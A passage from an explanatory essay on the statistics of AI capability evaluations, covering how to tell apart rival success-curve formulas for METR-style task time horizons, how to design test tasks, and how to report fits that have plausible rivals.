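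The best place to test isn't always where two curves are furthest apart. The gap between the logistic and Weibull curves is largest at about seven minutes, where their failure rates differ by seven percentage points, compared with four at one minute. But telling them apart with seven-minute tasks would take about 175 of them, because the number of failures varies more by chance when failures are more common.

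Statisticians have had similar trouble separating the logistic curve from the probit curve, which has the shape of the cumulative normal distribution. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) summarises a simulation study by Chen and Tsurumi, who needed at least 1,000 observations to tell the two apart using criteria such as AIC. None of the criteria worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) shows that the curves nearly coincide in the middle and differ in the tails. It also quotes William Feller's complaint that researchers fitted logistic growth curves to everything from bacteria to railways, although "most contradictory theoretical models can be supported by the same observational material".

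### Letting the rival refit

The table holds every curve's parameters fixed, which makes the rivals look easier to separate than they are. Suppose the system fails seven of 120 one-minute tasks. The logistic curve with a slope of 1 fits those results badly, with a log-likelihood about 4 units below the best possible. But if the evaluator refits the curve to all 180 results, its slope falls to about 0.73 and the total shortfall is only 0.6 units. The new tasks would therefore be evidence against a slope of 1, but hardly any evidence against the logistic formula. Refitting with a steeper slope could similarly weaken the evidence from 50 failures at 16 hours.

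In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for designing experiments to discriminate between two models, which Dette and Titoff (2009) explain in *Optimal discrimination designs*. The analyst assumes that one model is right, chooses how to divide the observations among the possible test conditions, and refits the rival to the results that model predicts. The best design, called T-optimal, maximizes the average squared difference that remains between the two models' predictions. When the models are close and the errors are normal, this design also gives a likelihood ratio test the most power. For other kinds of data, including passes and failures, a later version replaces the squared difference with the expected difference in log-likelihood.

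Dette and Titoff give an example in which the true curve is 1 + x + x³, the rival is a straight line, and x lies between −1 and 1. The best line is 1 + 1.75x. It differs from the true curve by 1/4 at −1, −½, ½ and 1, and by less everywhere else in that range, so a T-optimal design tests only at some or all of those four points. Some T-optimal designs use just three, which is too few to estimate the four coefficients of a cubic. A design that is good for choosing between formulas can therefore be bad for estimating their parameters. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) mentions compound designs that aim to do both.

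In the running example, the evaluator needs short, medium and long tasks so that the logistic curve can't be refitted to match the Weibull curve. If the Weibull curve is right, a rough calculation suggests she needs about 400 tasks, with about a quarter at one minute, a quarter at one hour and half at 16 hours. If she can't use tasks longer than four hours, she needs about 2,000.

These numbers also depend on the parameter values she assumes. With the best-fitting Weibull shape of 0.69 instead of 0.6, the predicted failure rate at one minute drops from 5.8% to 3.7%, and she would need about 390 one-minute tasks instead of 120, even with all parameters fixed. Dette and Titoff suggest averaging over plausible values, preparing for the worst case, or choosing tests in stages.

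In *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2011) ran an experiment in stages to compare two curves for how people forget, a power law and an exponential. After each stage, their method used the results so far to choose the delays before the next memory tests. An AI evaluator could choose task lengths the same way if she has tasks of many different lengths.

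Choosing the test conditions can help even when the tests aren't run in stages. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) compares designs for separating the probit curve from the complementary log-log curve, which is the Weibull curve plotted against the logarithm of time. Each design had 100 observations at each of five points. The optimised designs all had good average power, and some had considerably more than a design with spread-out points.

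### Hamilton's estimate for very high reliability

Hamilton estimates that separating the Weibull and logistic curves at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. He gives a failure rate of 0.01% for both curves, which must be a slip, since no number of tasks could distinguish equal rates. If the rates were 0.01% and 0.04%, the formula above would give about 15,000 tasks, so his estimate is reasonable for a roughly fourfold difference.

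Far fewer tasks would be enough if the curves' predictions differed more. In the running example, for tasks that take a person about a third of a second, the logistic curve predicts a 0.01% failure rate and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 0.28%. About 1,100 tasks could separate those rates, but it's hard to imagine a useful software task that short.

Hamilton also warns that short tasks may differ in kind from long ones. Picking the shell script out of four file names, for example, requires one piece of knowledge and no planning. A model might fail that task by misreading the instruction, and a day-long task by making a bad design decision. A precise failure rate on short tasks would help choose a curve for that range, but the same curve might not describe long tasks.

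### Building the tasks

Running the same tasks repeatedly can't replace adding new tasks. Six runs on each of 20 one-minute tasks produce 120 results, but if the runs on each task always agree, they are worth only 20 independent results. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, they are worth about 34. A system that always fails the same 5.8% of all such tasks would have a 30% chance of failing none of the 20.

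Short tasks also need very accurate scoring. If 4% of the one-minute tasks were broken, a system that followed the logistic curve would fail 5.6% of them, almost exactly what the Weibull curve predicts.

The main difficulties with long tasks are cost and timing. One human attempt at each of fifty 16-hour tasks would take 800 hours of skilled work, and four attempts at each would take 3,200.

Using rough estimates of task length would weaken the test. Suppose half the tasks recorded as 16 hours really take a third as long and the other half take three times as long. The exponential curve then predicts about 3% success instead of almost none, because the system would pass some of the shorter tasks. The predicted chance that the system fails all 50 tasks drops from 99% to 23%.

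Adding more tasks of the same kind may also leave the main uncertainty unchanged. Hardy, Azam and colleagues studied this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), using leaderboards for AI agents. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that lets a language system use tools, and some systems work better with one scaffold and some with another. Adding tasks averages out differences between tasks but not differences in how well a system works with a given scaffold.

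Reliability here runs from 0 to 1. With the scaffolds used so far, adding any number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its ranking of the underlying systems by at most about 0.10. Variety helped more when the aim was to rank systems across many kinds of work. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

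### Collecting a different kind of data

Some rivals, such as a falling hazard rate and a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, predict the same pattern of passes and failures at every task length. To separate them, the evaluator has to record something else or change how she runs the test.

An evaluator could record how much of a task each run completes before it fails. Suppose a system fails a particular one-hour task in about 50 of 100 runs. If the hazard rate is constant, about 29 of those failures should come in the first half of the task. A rate that rises as in a Weibull curve with k = 2 gives about 16, and one that falls as in a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 37. Chance typically moves these counts by three or four, so 100 runs would usually distinguish a rising rate from a constant one, and would often distinguish a falling rate from a constant one too. Repeating a single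 task helps because differences between tasks can't affect the result. However, the evaluator has to decide whether a run fails at its first mistake or only when it can no longer recover.

She could also make long tasks by joining independent parts. If a system passes task A 80% of the time and an unrelated task B 50% of the time, it should pass both in one session 40% of the time, unless the session's length itself causes errors. About 180 joined runs would be enough to detect a drop to 30%. Because she has measured each part separately, she can't mistake harder material for an effect of length. Swapping the order would show whether the system does worse on whichever part comes second. But joined tasks can't show how well a system handles long projects in which later work depends on earlier decisions.

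A third option is to change one suspected cause at a time. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) shows how to check in advance which changes are necessary. It uses logic questions whose answers are true, false or unknown, and tests whether a system changes its answer when, and only when, the correct answer changes. The paper lists seven possible behaviours, including the ideal one, and counts how many of the other six would produce the same observations as the ideal.

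| Observations collected | Behaviours that look the same as the ideal |
|---|---|
| Original questions only | 6 |
| Also questions edited so that the correct answer changes | 3 |
| Also questions edited without changing the correct answer | 2 |
| Also a second method of reading the system's answer | 1 |
| Also all six ways of assigning the three answers to the letters A, B and C | 0 |

A system that always keeps its original answer looks ideal if the evaluator only makes edits that shouldn't matter. Exposing it takes edits that change the correct answer, but those edits alone would miss a system that responds to every edit. Adding more unedited questions would not expose either behaviour. In the paper's words, an unidentified test "cannot be rescued by more data, only by a larger support", where support means the set of observations the test collects.

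The full test has 36 combinations of question, answer method and letter assignment. To shorten it, Luo, Huang and colleagues list, for each rival, the combinations that distinguish it from the ideal. They then search for the smallest set that includes at least one combination from every list. Two combinations are enough for these seven behaviours, though they might miss an eighth that nobody listed.

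The distinction affected the scores of two real language systems. They answered 62% of the original questions correctly, but only 32% under the stricter standard, which also requires the right response to both edits. One kind of edit replaces a supporting fact and the other adds an irrelevant one, so the edits also differ in length and wording, and the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause.

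### The rank condition

*Position: Benchmark Method-Comparisons Are Posterior Identifiability Problems* (ICML 2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between machine-learning methods. When a new method beats an old one on a benchmark, the gap alone doesn't determine how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm, from how well it suits that kind of workload, or from how well its implementation suits the hardware.

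Suppose A is the algorithm's effect, W is an extra benefit on long inputs, and H is an extra benefit on new hardware. Four invented experiments might give these results:

| Inputs | Hardware | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Long | New | A + W + H = 6 points |
| Short | New | A + H = 3 points |
| Medium | New | A + W/2 + H = 4.5 points |
| Long | Old | A + W = 5 points |

The first two experiments show that W is 3, but they leave A and H undetermined. The experiment with medium inputs doesn't determine them either, because its result is the average of the first two. The experiment with old hardware shows that H is 1, so A must be 2.

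The rank of a design is the number of experiments that provide new information in this sense. The first three rows have a rank of two, and adding the fourth raises it to three, which is enough to find all three effects. Estimating a single target may require a lower rank. For example, an experiment with short inputs on old hardware would measure A directly.

The paper uses a Bayesian version of this calculation. In its simulation, the posterior standard deviation of the algorithm's effect was 0.75 with one workload, essentially the same as the prior, and 0.012 with five. It fell sharply at three workloads, when the rank matched the number of unknown effects.

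A design with sufficient rank can still give an imprecise answer. In a second simulation, as the experiments became more alike, the rank stayed the same but the reduction in uncertainty relative to the prior fell from 95% to 27%. The paper recommends that benchmark comparisons list the unknown effects and report the rank of the design, how far the posterior narrowed, and a credible interval for the main gap.

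The rank condition is most useful when a few effects, such as W and H, apply across all the experiments. If each new workload interacts with the algorithm in its own way, each new result adds another unknown, so the rank stays below the number of unknowns.

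## Reporting a fit that has rivals

A 95% confidence interval shows how much an estimate would vary if an evaluator repeated the test with other tasks and runs and fitted the same formula. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Until someone runs the tests that would distinguish between the rival formulas, the evaluator has to report both the interval and how much the formulas' estimates differ.

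### What METR's intervals cover

In METR's bootstrap, each resample draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and about 37% don't appear. METR redraws tasks and runs in the same way and recalculates the family weights before each refit. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the refitted horizons.

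The interval therefore covers chance variation in which tasks were chosen and how the runs turned out. Every refit uses the same formula, human times and scoring rules, so the interval doesn't cover errors in them. It also doesn't cover differences between METR's tasks and the work someone might want to automate.

The intervals for two systems' horizons can overlap even when one system is clearly better. A sample of easier tasks lengthens every system's estimated horizon, so the errors are highly correlated. To compare two systems, an analyst should refit both to the same resampled tasks and report an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

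In his March note for METR, Barry judges that the results of reasonable alternative analyses generally fall within the intervals, which he calls very wide. That is plausible for the 50% horizon, because any curve that follows the observed success rates has to cross 50% in roughly the same place. The exceptions include some of the mid-range systems that Nguyen and Fithian refitted.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 99% horizon, as the running example shows. Each range in the last column is a profile likelihood range, calculated as if its formula were correct.

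| Formula | Loss of log-likelihood | 50% horizon | 99% horizon | 95% range for the 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 60 minutes | 36 seconds | 0.2 seconds to 3.7 minutes |
| Straight line | 0 | 60 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 44 seconds to 12 minutes |
| Weibull | 0.06 | 68 minutes | 9 seconds | 0.01 seconds to 1.7 minutes |
| Exponential | 1.3 | 78 minutes | 68 seconds | 47 seconds to 1.7 minutes |

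All four 50% horizons lie within the logistic curve's interval of 31 to 115 minutes, but the straight line's 99% horizon lies outside the ranges from the other three formulas. The exponential curve fits worst but has the narrowest range, because it has only one parameter to estimate.

More runs at the same lengths would make the intervals more misleading. With 100 times as many runs and the same success rates, the logistic curve would put the 99% horizon between about 28 and 47 seconds. The straight line would fit just as well and still put it at 6.2 minutes.

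METR expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons. That would be true if the shape of the success curve stayed the same across systems. But if the logistic slope rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the 99% horizon would become almost seven times longer with no change in the 50% horizon.

Forecast intervals can also leave out major sources of uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues tested how much the predicted date of a one-month horizon depends on the choice of tasks, runs and AI systems, the fitting method, and errors in human task times. Their 80% interval was about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. It excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

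### Showing every acceptable fit

The simplest way to report rival models is a table like the one above, with a row for each model that fits acceptably. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this for growth curves. Readers can see which answers depend on the choice of model, and anyone who rejects a model can ignore its row.

*A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections* describes a study of cod stocks that used seven ecological models. The study's researchers argued that weighted averages would understate the uncertainty, and that policymakers should see every projection along with its assumptions.

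A table also shows readers that the same data support contradictory predictions. If separate teams each publish one row, each prediction looks certain on its own, and readers may not realise that the data support both. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes".

The main objection is that a table is little help to someone who needs one number. Readers may also favor whichever conclusion appears in the most rows, even when several of those rows come from nearly identical models.

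### Giving the outer range

The between-model spread gives only the lowest and highest estimates in the table. For the running example, it is 60 to 78 minutes for the 50% horizon and 9 seconds to 6.2 minutes for the 99% horizon. The spread is quick to report and shows the extremes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used such ranges in its 2001 report, with envelopes that included all its scenarios.

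These figures leave out sampling error. Combining the four 95% ranges gives 0.01 seconds to 12 minutes for the 99% horizon, but that range has no known probability of containing the true value.

Critics point out that the spread depends on which rivals the analyst tried. The Cauchy curve, one of Barry's alternatives, also passes exactly through all three success rates in the running example. Its 99% horizon is less than a billionth of a second, so including it would make the range absurdly wide. Excluding the straight line, perhaps because it reaches 100% at about six minutes, would lower the upper end of the range to 68 seconds. Both decisions are defensible, but the analyst has to report them.

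Climate researchers have the same difficulty. Pollsters can correct an unrepresentative sample because they know the population they want to describe. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* asks what the equivalent population would be for climate scenarios. It could be every published scenario or every plausible one, including those nobody has modelled. Success curves have no obvious population either, so the spread covers only the models tried. Other reasonable models could give answers outside it.

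### Averaging the models

An analyst can instead combine the models' predictions, giving more weight to some than to others. Bayesian model averaging uses each model's posterior probability as its weight:

p(answer | data) = Σ p(answer | model, data) × p(model | data)

A model's posterior probability depends on how plausible the model was beforehand and on how well it predicts the results when averaged over its prior for the parameters. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that weighting models by this probability is appropriate when one of them is true. If none is, the closest one gets all the weight once there is enough data, which can make a wrong model look certain.

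The weights can also depend heavily on arbitrary priors. Suppose the data suggest that a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's weight relative to its rivals by about ten. If the model and a single rival each had a weight of 50%, the model's weight would fall to about 9%.

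Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which weights the models so that their combined prediction scores best on held-out data. A stacking weight isn't the probability that a model is true. In one of their examples, eight models predict which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch from a well contaminated with arsenic to a safe one. A simple model received a weight of 9% even though the most heavily weighted model included it as a special case. The simple model moderated the larger one's doubtful predictions for households very close to a safe well.

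If possible, Yao and colleagues would rather fit one larger model that includes the rivals. For the logistic and Weibull curves, such a model is

p = (1 + s × (t/c)^k)^(−1/s)

The family of curves with shape parameter s includes the logistic curve at s = 1 and approaches the Weibull curve as s approaches zero. The 60 runs hardly constrain s, because moving it from 1 to zero lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.06. Reporting this result would show that the data don't determine the curve's shape, which a single averaged curve would not show.

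Averaging across models is most useful for predicting cases like those already tested. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* recommends giving every model some weight in the average rather than dropping the implausible ones.

Averaging the four fitted curves can hide how much their 99% horizons differ. Weights based on AIC are about 27% for the logistic curve, 27% for the straight line, 26% for the Weibull curve and 20% for the exponential. The averaged curve has a 99% horizon of 34 seconds, close to the logistic curve's 36 seconds. This doesn't confirm the logistic estimate, because the four curves' estimates range from 9 seconds to 6.2 minutes. The weights come from results on tasks of 15 minutes or longer, so they can't show which formula is best for much shorter tasks.

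Averages of forecast dates have the same weakness. Moss imagines a reader who believes that growth is faster than exponential and gives the quadratic and power-law curves equal weight. The average of the two curves' mean dates for reaching a 50% horizon of 125 years is March 2030. Adding the saturating curve would leave no meaningful average date, because on that curve the horizon almost never reaches 125 years.

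One compromise is to average only models that agree. *Exploring consensus in 21st century projections of climatically suitable areas* grouped the projections of 17 climate models by similarity before averaging, so that contradictory projections wouldn't cancel each other out. Whatever the method, the analyst should state what determines the weights. *Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles* says the analyst should also state any assumption that the models are a sample from a larger population.

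### Giving bounds under stated assumptions

The fourth approach, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls partial identification, starts from assumptions about the success curve instead of a list of formulas. The analyst reports the whole identification region, then adds assumptions one at a time and shows how each narrows it. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the purpose is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

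The next table does this for the 99% horizon, treating the observed success rates of 80%, 50% and 20% as exact. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Success never rises as tasks get longer | Anywhere up to 15 minutes |
| The hazard rate never rises as tasks get longer | Up to 41 seconds |
| The hazard rate for the shortest tasks is at most twice its average over the first 15 minutes | 20 to 41 seconds |
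| The success curve is logistic | 36 seconds |

An 80% success rate at 15 minutes implies a total hazard of −ln 0.8, or 0.223, over those 15 minutes, and 99% success corresponds to a total hazard of 0.01. At a constant hazard rate, the total would reach 0.01 after 41 seconds. If the hazard rate falls with task length, it is higher at the start and the total reaches 0.01 sooner, so 41 seconds is an upper limit. Because of sampling error, 16 passes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate at 15 minutes as high as about 93%, which would raise the limit to just over two minutes.

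Manski states the trade-off as the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The table lets readers stop at the last row they find believable. Someone who thinks the hazard rate might rise with task length has to stop at the first row.

Manski also criticises the use of Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses that fit equally well. He knows of no serious reason why simpler hypotheses would be more likely to be true, and asks whether choosing the simplest one leads to good decisions. This challenges Ord's original case for the exponential curve, which rested partly on its simplicity. Ord could reply that a model with fewer parameters makes riskier predictions, and that their success counts in its favour, but this only helps where there are results to test the predictions.

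Bounds that rest on weak assumptions are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for missing survey data in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that bounds can also leave out relevant evidence. For example, if the system had passed 19 instead of 16 of its 20 runs at 15 minutes, the first row of the table would be the same. The paper proposes reporting bounds together with whatever the data determine, which here means the three success rates.

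One estimate with an interval and a short table of rival fits is usually enough when the target is inside the tested range. Outside that range, bounds and the full table are more informative than an average.

### What a written result should include

A reader should be able to find seven things in the report:

- The target quantity, with its success level, the tasks it refers to and whether it is typical or marginal.
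- The assumptions that fix the scale. For an ability score, these include the convention for its zero and unit. For a time horizon, they include how the evaluator measured human time.
- The rivals fitted and the reason for choosing each, along with any that the evaluator rejected.
- The differences in held-out score, with their standard errors. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, give intervals for the differences and treat the task family as the unit.
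- The task lengths, dates or success levels at which the rivals diverge.
- The decisions about data and scoring that the evaluator varied, and their effects.
- The results that would change the conclusion.

A report on the running example could read as follows.

> We estimated the human task lengths at which the system passes 50% and 99% of its runs, averaged over tasks of that length. The system made 20 runs at each of three lengths and passed 16 at 15 minutes, 10 at 1 hour and 4 at 4 hours. These lengths are recorded human times, except that the four-hour figure is an expert's estimate. We fitted the standard logistic curve, an exponential curve to test for a constant hazard rate, a Weibull curve to let that rate change, and a straight line to test whether an S-shape is necessary. The 50% horizon is about one hour (95% interval 31 to 115 minutes on the logistic curve), and the other three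 fits give 60 to 78 minutes. With the logistic and Weibull curves, changing the length of the longest tasks to two hours or counting two doubtful runs as failures gives 44 to 68 minutes. The runs do not determine the 99% horizon. Estimates range from 9 seconds to 6 minutes because the formulas diverge below 15 minutes, where we have no runs. When we predicted the four-hour runs from the shorter ones, the logistic curve's total log score was better than the exponential curve's by 2.7 (standard error 2.8) and the Weibull curve's by 0.6 (standard error 1.2), and it tied with the straight line's. These differences do not establish which formula is best, and none of the fits shows why the system fails more often on longer tasks. Results from 300 varied one-minute tasks with reliable scoring could change the conclusion about the 99% horizon. No failures would suggest that it is longer than one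 minute, and seven or more would suggest that it is shorter.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Many overstatements describe a pattern in the results as if it were the cause. In each row of the next table, a good fit can support the first sentence, but the second needs further evidence.

| Claim about the fit | Stronger claim | Evidence the stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls with task length as a constant hazard rate predicts. | Agents fail at a constant rate. | Records of when failures occur within tasks |
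| One number per system predicts most benchmark scores well. | One general ability drives all scores. | Experiments that improve one skill and measure the others |
| Time horizons on this suite have grown exponentially. | AI capability grows exponentially. | A reason to treat equal steps on the chosen scale as equal gains in capability |
| The test did not detect a difference between the two models. | The two models predict equally well. | An interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter |
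| On the logistic curve, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds. | The system is 99% reliable on 36-second tasks. | Several hundred varied tasks of about that length |

Even the first claim has to match the data. It would be acceptable for the 60 invented runs but not for METR's results, where success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. Ord was suitably cautious in phrasing the half-life in his title as a question.

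Naming the assumption behind an estimate is more helpful than adding "may" or "roughly". Readers of "The 99% horizon may be about 36 seconds" could infer that the true value is probably near 36 seconds. It is clearer to write "The 99% horizon is 36 seconds if the logistic curve holds below 15 minutes, and 6 minutes if the straight line does", because readers can then see what the number depends on.

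### Signs of an untested fit

Readers can often tell from a publication itself that nobody has tested its explanation against serious rivals:

- It fits only one formula, or compares that formula only with one that obviously fails.
- The evidence for the formula is a high R² or a curve that passes close to the points. Rival curves may do equally well.
- The error bands cover only one formula. *The Customer Is the Builder* is careful to say that its bands reflect variation between AI systems but not the sampling of tasks, and that its dates assume the trend continues. However, it fits only straight-line trends, so its bands don't show how much the dates depend on that choice.
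- The main number lies far outside the tested range. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extending results with untenable assumptions.
- A parameter has the name of a cause, such as "failure rate" or "general ability", but the publication offers no evidence for that cause beyond the fit.
- The comparison with rivals is out of date. METR's method page defends the exponential trend partly with a comparison that covers only systems released up to March 2025.
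- The held-out test removes single runs while leaving other runs of the same task in the data, or the publication ranks models by score without giving the uncertainty in the differences.
- The publication gives no results for other reasonable human times, task selections or scoring rules, and doesn't release the data that would let someone else try them.
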